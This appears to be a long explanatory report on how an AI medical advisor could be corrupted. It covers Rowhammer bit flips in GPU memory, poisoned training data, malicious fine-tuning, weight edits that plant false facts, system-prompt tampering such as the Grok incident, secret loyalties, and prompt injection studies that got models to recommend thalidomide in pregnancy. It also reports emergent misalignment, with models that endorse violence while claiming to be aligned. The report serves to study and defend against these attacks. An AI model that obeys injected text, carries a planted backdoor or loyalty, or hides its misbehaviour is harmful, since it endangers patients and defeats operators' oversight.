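The attack works only if the attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim, as can happen when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one. The GPU's error correction also has to be off.

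### What error correction can and cannot do

An *error-correcting code* (ECC) is a set of extra stored bits that let memory repair or report some bit flips. Each extra bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If one data bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. Two flips produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the hardware can report the error but not repair it. Three flips can produce the same pattern as one flip elsewhere, in which case the hardware flips a correct bit and reports a successful repair.

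ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, which produced only single-bit flips. ECC is off by default on the A6000, where it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA responded to the attacks by recommending that customers turn it on.

In September 2026, a team including the same researchers showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that ECC is not always enough. With ECC off, they flipped far more bits than before, between about 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four models of workstation card. With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat the code. The team then turned ECC on for an A6000 and attacked four sections of its memory. This caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that got through silently because the card changed a fourth bit and logged the error as corrected.

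An error that the card detects but cannot correct makes the card stop working until somebody resets it, so users at least notice that the advisor has crashed. The team could cause about one such crash an hour, and recovery in a cloud data centre can take 20 minutes.

The researchers also took over the computer. A GPU keeps a table of which program may use which part of memory, and by corrupting this table they gave a program with ordinary permissions full administrator control. They did not alter any AI model's output, but an attacker with that control could replace a model's weights, which is much easier than using Rowhammer to flip bits in them one at a time.

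ECC also does nothing about errors outside the memory. If a slow signal in an ageing chip makes a multiplication give the wrong result, the memory stores that result without error and all the ECC checks pass. Catching these errors takes checks on the calculation itself, such as checksums.

### Data-centre memory

The large AI services mostly run on data-centre GPUs with a different type of memory, called high-bandwidth memory. Lin and colleagues failed to flip any bits in this memory on an A100 in the GPUHammer experiments, and the GPUThor team failed on an A30. The stronger attack also failed on the L4 and L40, two newer data-centre cards that use the same general type of memory as the vulnerable workstation cards.

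This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't prove safety. The GPUHammer paper mentions earlier laboratory tests with special equipment that did flip bits in an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Such memory can also have built-in error correction, which might have hidden single flips from the researchers. Both teams designed their attacks for the workstation cards, so another attack might do better.

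Workstation cards are also used in data centres. The GPUThor team rented three of its four vulnerable GPU models from a cloud company, which did not let customers turn ECC on. A small firm that runs a medical chatbot on rented cards like these is probably more exposed than users of ChatGPT or Claude. The firm can reduce the risk by renting a whole GPU, because the attack works on another customer's data only if that data shares a section of memory with the attacker's.

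### Making a language model say something chosen

GPUHammer made its victims useless at everything. An attacker who wants people to follow bad advice needs targeted corruption instead.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flipping one bit made a language model answer an ordinary question with "humans should be exterminated". The attacker needs an account that can run programs on the victim's computer and a map of the model's most sensitive bits. They report causing physical bit flips in as little as 32 seconds in the main memory of a computer running a very small model, with 1.5 billion weights.

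There are two reasons to be cautious about this. The paper reports that flipping the bits in its most dangerous category led to harmful content in 91.2% of samples, but its description of the set-up refers to "500-bit flip units", so it is unclear how many of the results came from flipping a single bit. The text also gives a figure for one part of the model that the paper's table lists under another part.

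The physical attack is puzzling too. Yan and colleagues report a rate of about 464 memory accesses per second. Ordinary computer memory refreshes each row at least every 64 milliseconds, so that rate allows only about 30 accesses between refreshes. According to measurements cited in the GPUHammer paper, flipping a bit takes between 4,800 and 139,000, depending on the type of memory. Perhaps the reported rate is for long bursts of accesses, not single ones. The main text does not name the memory module, so another laboratory would have trouble checking.

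Even if every result is right, the attack would be a poor way to mislead patients, because anyone who asked the chatbot a few questions would see that it was broken. Flipping the bits that led to harmful content cut the model's accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, study corruption closer to the kind that would matter for advice. They tried to make three open models give particular false answers to two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. Their software searches for bits to flip that make the false answer more likely while affecting answers to unrelated questions as little as possible. It rules out any flip that would push a weight outside the normal range for its layer, so it never turns 0.5 into 32,768.

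Between 3 and 14 bit flips were enough, depending on the model and the number format. With four flips, one model named William Henry Harrison as the first president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain, but still solved 81% of a set of school maths problems. After each of three earlier attacks that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, the same model solved 10% or fewer.

Plausible falsehoods were the easiest to plant. It took one flip to make the model name Harrison, who was a president, and eight to make it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese given name. Harrison took fewer flips because the model already gave him a higher probability of being the answer. Guo and colleagues measure this with the average negative logarithm of the probability of the false answer's tokens. It was 7.5 for Harrison, or about 1 in 1,800 per token, and 15.4 for Sakiko, or about 1 in 5 million per token. Planting two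 implausible answers together took 32 flips and cut the maths score to 60%.

This is bad for anyone relying on an advisor, because plausible wrong answers are also the hardest for a person to catch. "Yes, that's fine" is a plausible reply to the question about ibuprofen, so it might take few bit flips to produce. This is an extrapolation, because Guo and colleagues did not try any medical questions, and they measured success on the same two questions they had used to choose the bits.

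They also probably did not produce the false answers with physical flips. They describe a Rowhammer set-up on a PC with a 2012 processor and 8 GB of an old type of memory, in which they found about 5.5 million bits they could flip. But a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB in a 16-bit format, so it could not have fitted whole into that memory. Their table of results does not separate physical flips from changes made in software, so it is safer to treat the false answers as simulated.

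The attacker in the study has to run a program on the same machine as the model, and needs a complete copy of the weights to search for the right bits. If a hospital runs an open model on a shared computer, the attacker can download the weights. An outsider would have to steal the weights of Claude or ChatGPT first.

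## Can an attacker alter the model or its standing instructions?

An attacker who wants an AI advisor to give bad advice can publish text that developers may use to train the model, or upload a corrupted model that a hospital might download. An employee with the right access can also rewrite the system prompt. All of these are easier than flipping bits in a chip's memory.

### Planting false medicine in the training data

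Much of the text a model learns from in *pretraining*, the first stage of its training, comes from the web. Someone who puts false articles online before a developer collects this text may get the model to learn from them.

Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this attack in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They planted false medical information in a popular training set, and even a small amount could produce a harmful model, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary. NYU Langone, the health system that publicised the work, says the training set was the Pile and an AI system wrote the falsehoods. One was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic. The team also showed that an attacker could hide such articles in a web page's code, where visitors would not see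 them but data-gathering software might collect them.

Replacing 0.001% of the training data with poisoned data made inaccurate answers about 5% more likely, according to Carew's summary for doctors. The P value was 0.038, meaning that if the poison had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in 100. This is fairly weak evidence for the exact size of the rise, and it comes from a single training set.

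The poisoned models did about as well as the others on standard medical benchmarks. A benchmark covers much of medicine and reports one score, so a few planted falsehoods can have little effect on it. If 10 questions out of 1,000 concern the falsehoods and the model gets all 10 wrong, its score falls by at most one percentage point. Nobody would notice a drop that small, because a score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

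### What 250 documents can do

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training data. An attacker therefore doesn't need to plant many more documents to affect a larger model, even though larger models train on more text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

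Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers measured gibberish by its *perplexity*, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model would consider improbable. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is

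$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right).$$

A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%, about a sixth of the share Alber and colleagues used.

It is much less clear that 250 documents could make an advisor give believable bad advice. Patients would notice gibberish. The trigger also made the attack easier, because no clean document trained the model to respond differently to that phrase. Accurate pages about warfarin would work against a false claim about it, and a larger training set contains more of those pages, so the number of documents needed might grow with the training set.

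Souly and colleagues also tested a less destructive backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. But this backdoor also relied on a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

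### Believable falsehoods

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted claims that a reader might believe. Some favoured Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's, such as the claim that it had milder side effects. They then compared the probability a model assigned to a sentence favouring Pfizer with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped.

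A clean model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the attacker's side in 52.5% of such pairs, averaged over three pairs of companies. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. *Instruction tuning*, which is training on example conversations, then cut the shift to between two and three percentage points when the conversations contained no poison. The smallest models kept much more of the bias, while the largest kept none if the planted text had no question-and-answer labels to reveal it. This is somewhat reassuring for chatbot users, though 1.3 billion weights is small by current standards.

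Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an outsider could get such text into a training set by commenting on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters. The chance of success for a random page is the product of the three:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

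At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so they may have underestimated the sites' defences.

Some developers use software to rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the biased claims. Believable falsehoods are therefore more likely than gibberish to get into the training data, though they may not last there.

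False claims have a much stronger effect when they appear late in a model's training. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight finished models, the largest with 48 billion weights, on text that included 1,000 statements of each falsehood, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 96% to 100% of cases.

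The effect on decisions was smaller and less predictable. Tian and Rizoiu asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one city out of eight. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on true statements. But they also led to other wrong cities. One model's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, and the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of those points. If a poisoned medical advisor behaved similarly, a false belief about one drug could lead it to wrongly recommend another that the attacker had never mentioned.

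Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson, but police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, a model said in 15 of 36 answers about the fires that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson. The models often repeated the story without the false number, so a fact-checker searching for "183" would have missed it.

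At least one outsider has reportedly poisoned a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. They do not report any effect on people who asked the model ordinary questions.

### Retraining a finished model

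Companies often adapt a general model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it briefly on examples of the answers they want. Whoever controls those examples has far more influence over the model than someone who leaves comments on websites. Banerjee and Aarne note most of this data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. An outsider can instead fine-tune an open model and offer the result to others.

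In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 1,000 summaries of real hospital notes paired with harmful answers. The answers discouraged Covid-19 vaccination, ordered unnecessary scans, or prescribed ibuprofen together with warfarin, the combination the woman asks the pharmacy chatbot about. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the same models on sound answers, then tested every version on 200 other patients.

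| Model | Recommends the vaccine, after sound training | After poisoned training | Recommends the dangerous drug combination, after sound training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

The poisoned models also gave plausible reasons, for example explaining how a vaccine might worsen the patient's existing illness.

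Yang and colleagues report that poisoning made little or no difference to scores on three standard sets of medical questions, but their figures for GPT-4o are more mixed. The model trained to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher on all three sets than its unpoisoned counterpart. The model that prescribed the two drugs together lost less than 1.5 points on two sets but 6.5 on the third, and the one that discouraged vaccination lost between 2 and 3.7 points on each. The largest drops are hard to explain by chance. Still, a hospital could not tell from a lower score which advice had changed, and might put the drop down to ordinary variation between versions.

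These attacks needed many poisoned examples. The harmful advice became more common as the poisoned share of the training set grew, and for some scans it levelled off only when about three-quarters of the examples were poisoned. This seems to conflict with the 250-document result, and the most likely explanation is that these attacks had no trigger. Without one, the sound and poisoned examples give opposite advice on the same kind of patient, so each sound example works against the attack. A trigger lets the model learn both behaviours. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests only after a trigger, and adding 100 times as much clean data barely weakened the attack.

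### Editing single facts

An attacker with access to the weights can also change a particular fact without any training examples. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer.

The method treats the layer as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads "insulin", the layer receives a list of numbers $k$ that represents the subject, and multiplies it by a grid of weights $W$ to produce another list, which represents what the model associates with insulin. The attacker works out a list $v$ that would lead the model to the false statement, for instance that insulin treats low blood sugar. (Insulin lowers blood sugar, so this advice could kill.) In its simplest form, the edit replaces $W$ with

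$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives $v$, so the model produces the false association. For a subject whose list of numbers is orthogonal to $k$, the added term is zero and the model's answer stays the same.

Han and colleagues tested the attack on 1,025 false medical statements. The model became much more likely to produce the false version and less likely to produce the true one, even when they reworded the prompt. Its perplexity on unrelated text did not change. In a separate test, they edited false statements into a newer model, Llama-3, for 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edits changed its answers to only 36% of the questions.

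Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights a lower priority than poisoned data, because developers would notice a jump in the model's error. That is a fair point about the crude changes they discuss, such as adding random noise, but the edits by Han and colleagues caused no such jump. A comparison with the original file would expose them, which is one reason for developers to sign their models. (It would not expose an attacker who flips bits only in the computer's memory.)

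A hospital that downloads an edited model may have no original to compare it with. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that a demonstration called *PoisonGPT* used an earlier version of this technique to make an open model spread misinformation, and that the edited model was then uploaded to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

### When bad advice on one subject spreads

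Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad advice can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on code with security holes. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, the models then endorsed violence and claimed that AIs should enslave humans, although the training data contained only code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Turner and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026).

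When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The effect therefore seems to come from what the examples imply about their writer's intentions. If the same holds for medicine, a list of dangerous prescriptions labelled "find the mistake" should do much less damage than the same list presented as sincere advice.

Later work explains this through *personas*, patterns inside a model that correspond to types of character. At each token, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers $h$, and some directions in the space of such lists go with particular traits. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, researchers can remove it from the state by computing

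$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data produced a misalignment rate of 27.7%. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning cut this to zero, and adding them to a model without the bad training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. The harmful persona was already in the model, and fine-tuning brought it out. According to the paper, such rates depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask.

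In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with four open models. Bad fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature by hand caused a sound model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening one returned a misaligned model nearly to normal. The researchers traced these features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples based on the same content did. This suggests that an attacker would gain more from getting access to the fine-tuning data than from posting villainous stories online.

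A hospital would be unwise to rely on emergent misalignment to reveal a poisoned advisor. It could help, since a chatbot that praises violence is easy to spot. But in an experiment described in *Knowingly Wrong*, diluting the bad examples with clean data hid the problem from general tests, although it persisted on prompts that resembled the bad training. Asking the chatbot about itself may not help either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data and found that some versions gave harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned AI systems.

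### Changing the system prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so an insider who can edit it can change the model's behavior without changing its weights. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics. This went on for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

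xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company's review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to its statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

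The change counts as an attack only if it was unauthorised, and the evidence for that is xAI's word. If a manager had approved it, it would have been a specification fault. Grok told a user that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. That reply doesn't settle the matter, because a model cannot tell from its prompt whether the person who wrote an instruction had permission.

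xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change its review process and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders examine the approved text, though they still have to trust that the servers are using it.

People noticed the Grok change because it affected answers about baseball. An instruction that applied only to questions about painkillers would have been much harder to spot. Yang and colleagues added a line to GPT-4's prompt telling it to include ibuprofen and warfarin in its list of drugs whatever the patient's condition. Its rate of recommending this dangerous combination rose from 0.5% to 80.6%, slightly more than fine-tuning achieved. A similar line cut its recommendations of the Covid-19 vaccine from 100% to 4%. Patients do not normally see the system prompt, so they would see only the recommendation and the reasons for it.

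However, prompts control a model's behavior imprecisely. In July 2025 xAI removed another directive after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). An attacker's instruction can likewise have unintended effects that reveal it.

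### Hidden loyalties

A model has a *hidden loyalty*, or secret loyalty, if somebody has deliberately made it favour one party without telling its users, operators or auditors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes these loyalties by how often they operate and how much freedom the model has. The simplest is an ordinary backdoor, where the model takes one fixed action when it receives a password. At the other extreme, the model looks for opportunities to serve that party in every conversation and decides for itself how best to do so.

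*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, urges researchers to prioritize the problem. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, considers an extreme case in which an attacker uses poisoned data to make advanced AI systems help him seize power.

Researchers have demonstrated something much narrower. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three open models to encourage harmful actions that favoured a particular politician, but only with certain users. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a deployed product, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Nobody has shown that this was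 deliberate, and xAI said it was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

Lamerton and Roger controlled the final stage of training. At a large AI company, only an insider or someone who had broken in could do that. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that an outsider could create a sophisticated loyalty by putting text on the public web, because the attacker can't control which documents survive filtering or what the model learns from them. They suspect that a complex loyalty needs more precision than this method allows.

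Even an insider might fail to make a model secretly loyal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers several obstacles, although its author expects the risk to become serious within a few years. One obstacle is emergent misalignment. A model trained to favour one dictator might learn to support authoritarian governments in general, and everyone would notice. The author replies that two experiments, including the one by Lamerton and Roger, found no such spillover. Those experiments involved narrow loyalties, though, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce broad ones.

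Later training is a more serious obstacle. If an attacker adds a loyalty nine months into a year of training, the remaining three months may erase it, much as instruction tuning erased most of the bias in the models that Graf and colleagues poisoned. The attacker could wait until the end, but companies keep updating their models after release. To make the loyalty last, the attacker would probably also have to make the model resist retraining, which is much harder than making it favour somebody. The model would also have to hide its purpose from developers who can read much of its written reasoning.

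Another objection is that a hidden loyalty would not have been worth the trouble. *Secretly loyal AIs* argued in October 2025 that Claude 4 Opus, then a recent model, was not intelligent enough to advance anyone's interests meaningfully, so a sensible attacker would wait for a more capable one. Models have improved a great deal since then. The argument also assumes that the attacker wants something on the scale of a coup. A drug company that wanted a medical chatbot to favour its painkiller would not need a highly intelligent model, and it could profit even if the loyalty worked only some of the time and disappeared with the next update.

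## Can an attacker corrupt what the advisor reads and remembers?

An attacker who cannot access a model's weights or system prompt may still be able to add text that the model reads before it answers. In the pharmacy chatbot's case, an attacker may have written part of the woman's question, the page on drug interactions or the stored note about her mother's warfarin.

### Instructions and data in one stream

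Prompt injection is possible because the software joins everything the model reads into one sequence of tokens. If $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user's question and $d$ the retrieved documents, the model computes the probability of each new token as

$$p(y_t \mid s, u, d, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A sentence in $d$ can change this probability just as a sentence in $s$ can. Developers put special markers between the parts, and they train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's and to treat documents as material to read. But the model learns these priorities from examples, so they usually hold but sometimes fail. Older kinds of software can be more reliable. For example, a well-written database program stores whatever a patient types in the name field and never runs it as a command.

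A medical advisor can't ignore every instruction in a document. Drug leaflets consist largely of instructions that the advisor has to pass on, such as "do not take this with ibuprofen", and a forged leaflet would look much the same.

In a *direct* injection, the user is the attacker and types the malicious text. This mostly threatens the operator or other patients, because the attacker is the one who receives the corrupted answer. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 paper on health systems, describes a user who tries to make a hospital's system list its patients with HIV. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker's text is in a web page, an email or a medical record, and the user asks an honest question without knowing the text is there.

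The third route is to alter the user's message on its way to the model. A malicious browser extension or plug-in adds text after she presses Enter. She doesn't see the addition, and the model receives it as part of her message, so training the model to distrust documents does not help.

### Thalidomide for a pregnant patient

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated this third route in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, using 12 scenarios in which an attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular treatment. In the mildest, the attacker promoted red ginseng to people with diabetes or high blood pressure, who might then put off proper treatment. In others, the attacker promoted the opioid oxycodone for a cough or a headache, and in one, thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

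Every conversation had six turns. The patient asked for a treatment at turn 3, the model made its main recommendation at turn 4, the patient asked about safety at turn 5, and the model gave follow-up advice at turn 6. In the attacked conversations, software added the injected text to the patient's message at turn 3. In the milder scenarios, this text tied the product to the patient's own circumstances. In the most dangerous ones, it contained forged research reviews or guideline extracts credited to reputable sources.

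The team ran each scenario three times on three small commercial models, which makes 108 attacked conversations, and ran another 108 without the attack.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All attacked conversations | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

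Without the attack, the models gave unsafe advice at turn 4 in 4 of 108 conversations (3.7%), though elsewhere the paper counts only one such answer. The 108 attacked conversations are weaker evidence than 108 independent ones would be, because each model was tested on each scenario three times and repeats tend to give similar results. But the gap between 94% and 4% is far too large for this repetition to explain.

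The paper's results for two severity groups seem to be swapped. It reports success in 33 of 36 conversations with extremely high potential for harm and in 42 of 45 with high potential. But its list of scenarios has five in the extremely high group, which makes 45 conversations, and four in the high group, which makes 36. The six failed attacks also fit the list, with three for thalidomide, graded extremely high, and three for oxycodone in patients with coughs, graded high. The success rate for the most dangerous advice was therefore probably 93.3%, slightly above the 91.7% in the abstract.

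The persistence figure matters more to patients. In 69.4% of the attacked conversations, the model was still giving the bad recommendation at turn 6, after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe. The injected text stays in the conversation and the model reads it again before each reply, so a worried patient who asks the same chatbot for reassurance is relying on the same corrupted text. The attack does not explain all the bad advice in the opioid scenarios. At turn 6, the bad advice appeared in 18 of 36 attacked conversations, but also in 10 of 36 without an attack, mostly in a mild form.

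In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models, with five runs each. This time the code put hidden instructions before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. In the remaining run, Claude's answers began to reflect the injected text, but Claude then corrected itself. None of the models recommended the drug without the attack.

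Five runs are so few that five successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 48%, though even that would be appalling for thalidomide. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and much older model, had refused thalidomide in all three of its attacked conversations. Lee and colleagues had refined the attack in the meantime, so a model's refusal of one version is weak evidence that it will refuse the next.

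The second attack's assumptions are harder to defend. Malicious code runs in the patient's browser and rewrites her message before it is sent. Code with that much control could usually rewrite the answer on her screen too, in which case the model's resistance to the attack would not matter. The attacker does gain something by going through the model, which adapts the bad advice to the patient and produces arguments for it when she asks questions. But either way, the fix is to remove the malicious code. The results matter most for attackers with less access, such as those using a plug-in that can add text to a message but can't change the display. The paper mentions compromised plug-ins as a possible route but did not test one.

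### Results on newer models

Tests of newer models mostly show much lower success rates, but they tend to measure whether hidden text makes an AI agent take a harmful action, such as changing a file. Few measure whether hidden text changes medical advice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own test, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. The earlier score matches that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks but only about 0.05% of direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Part of GPT-6 Astra's gain may be specific to the test, because OpenAI trains its models against the same automated attacker it uses to evaluate them.

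Anthropic's Opus 5 did even better on one measure, resisting every attack in 129 test scenarios when it worked as a browser agent in the company's own software, The Decoder reports. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. But OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

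These rates are low, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, as February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. When that model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 95% by the 15th. It was actually 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

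An attacker who hides text in a popular web page gets a new attempt each time an assistant reads it. If assistants read the page for 10,000 people and the attack works 0.21% of the time, about 21 people get a corrupted answer. The attacker can't choose which people are affected, but that doesn't matter if the attacker is, for example, a company promoting a painkiller.

Human attackers succeeded more often against slightly older models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it made the model do something harmful and left no sign of it in the reply to the user.

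In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. Something similar could happen with a medical advisor that summarises a patient's letters, and the omission would be very hard to notice.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because the participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. A stranger who plants text on a website has to guess both. But the rates count every failed draft of an attack, and a determined attacker needs only one that works.

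*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, shows how much attack success rates depend on the models and attacks tested. On average, 19.6% of its attacks succeeded against a set of models that included some as old as GPT-4o-mini. The injected text also made models worse at the user's own task. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of tasks normally and 62.6% under attack, as judged by another language model.

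A low score on these tests would not guarantee a safe answer in the thalidomide scenario. OpenAI's direct test measures whether a user can override the operator's or developer's instructions. The patient's altered message can present forged evidence that a drug is safe without overriding any instructions, and whether the attack works then depends on whether the model rejects it.

### A false sentence in a doctor's note

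A study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 tested how models handle false content that carries no hidden instruction. The researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries, which record a patient's treatment and the advice for recovery at home. One recommendation told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution.

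The team also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the team tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

The models accepted about 32% of the fabricated information overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. GPT-4o accepted the fewest false claims among the models that gave usable answers, at 10.6%, while the worst models accepted up to 63.6%.

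Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The comparison between hospital notes and Reddit is not enough to show this. The Reddit posts contained well-known myths, and a model has probably seen many web pages debunking them, but it would not have seen any debunking a recommendation that a doctor made up for the study. Some of the gap may therefore come from the claims themselves.

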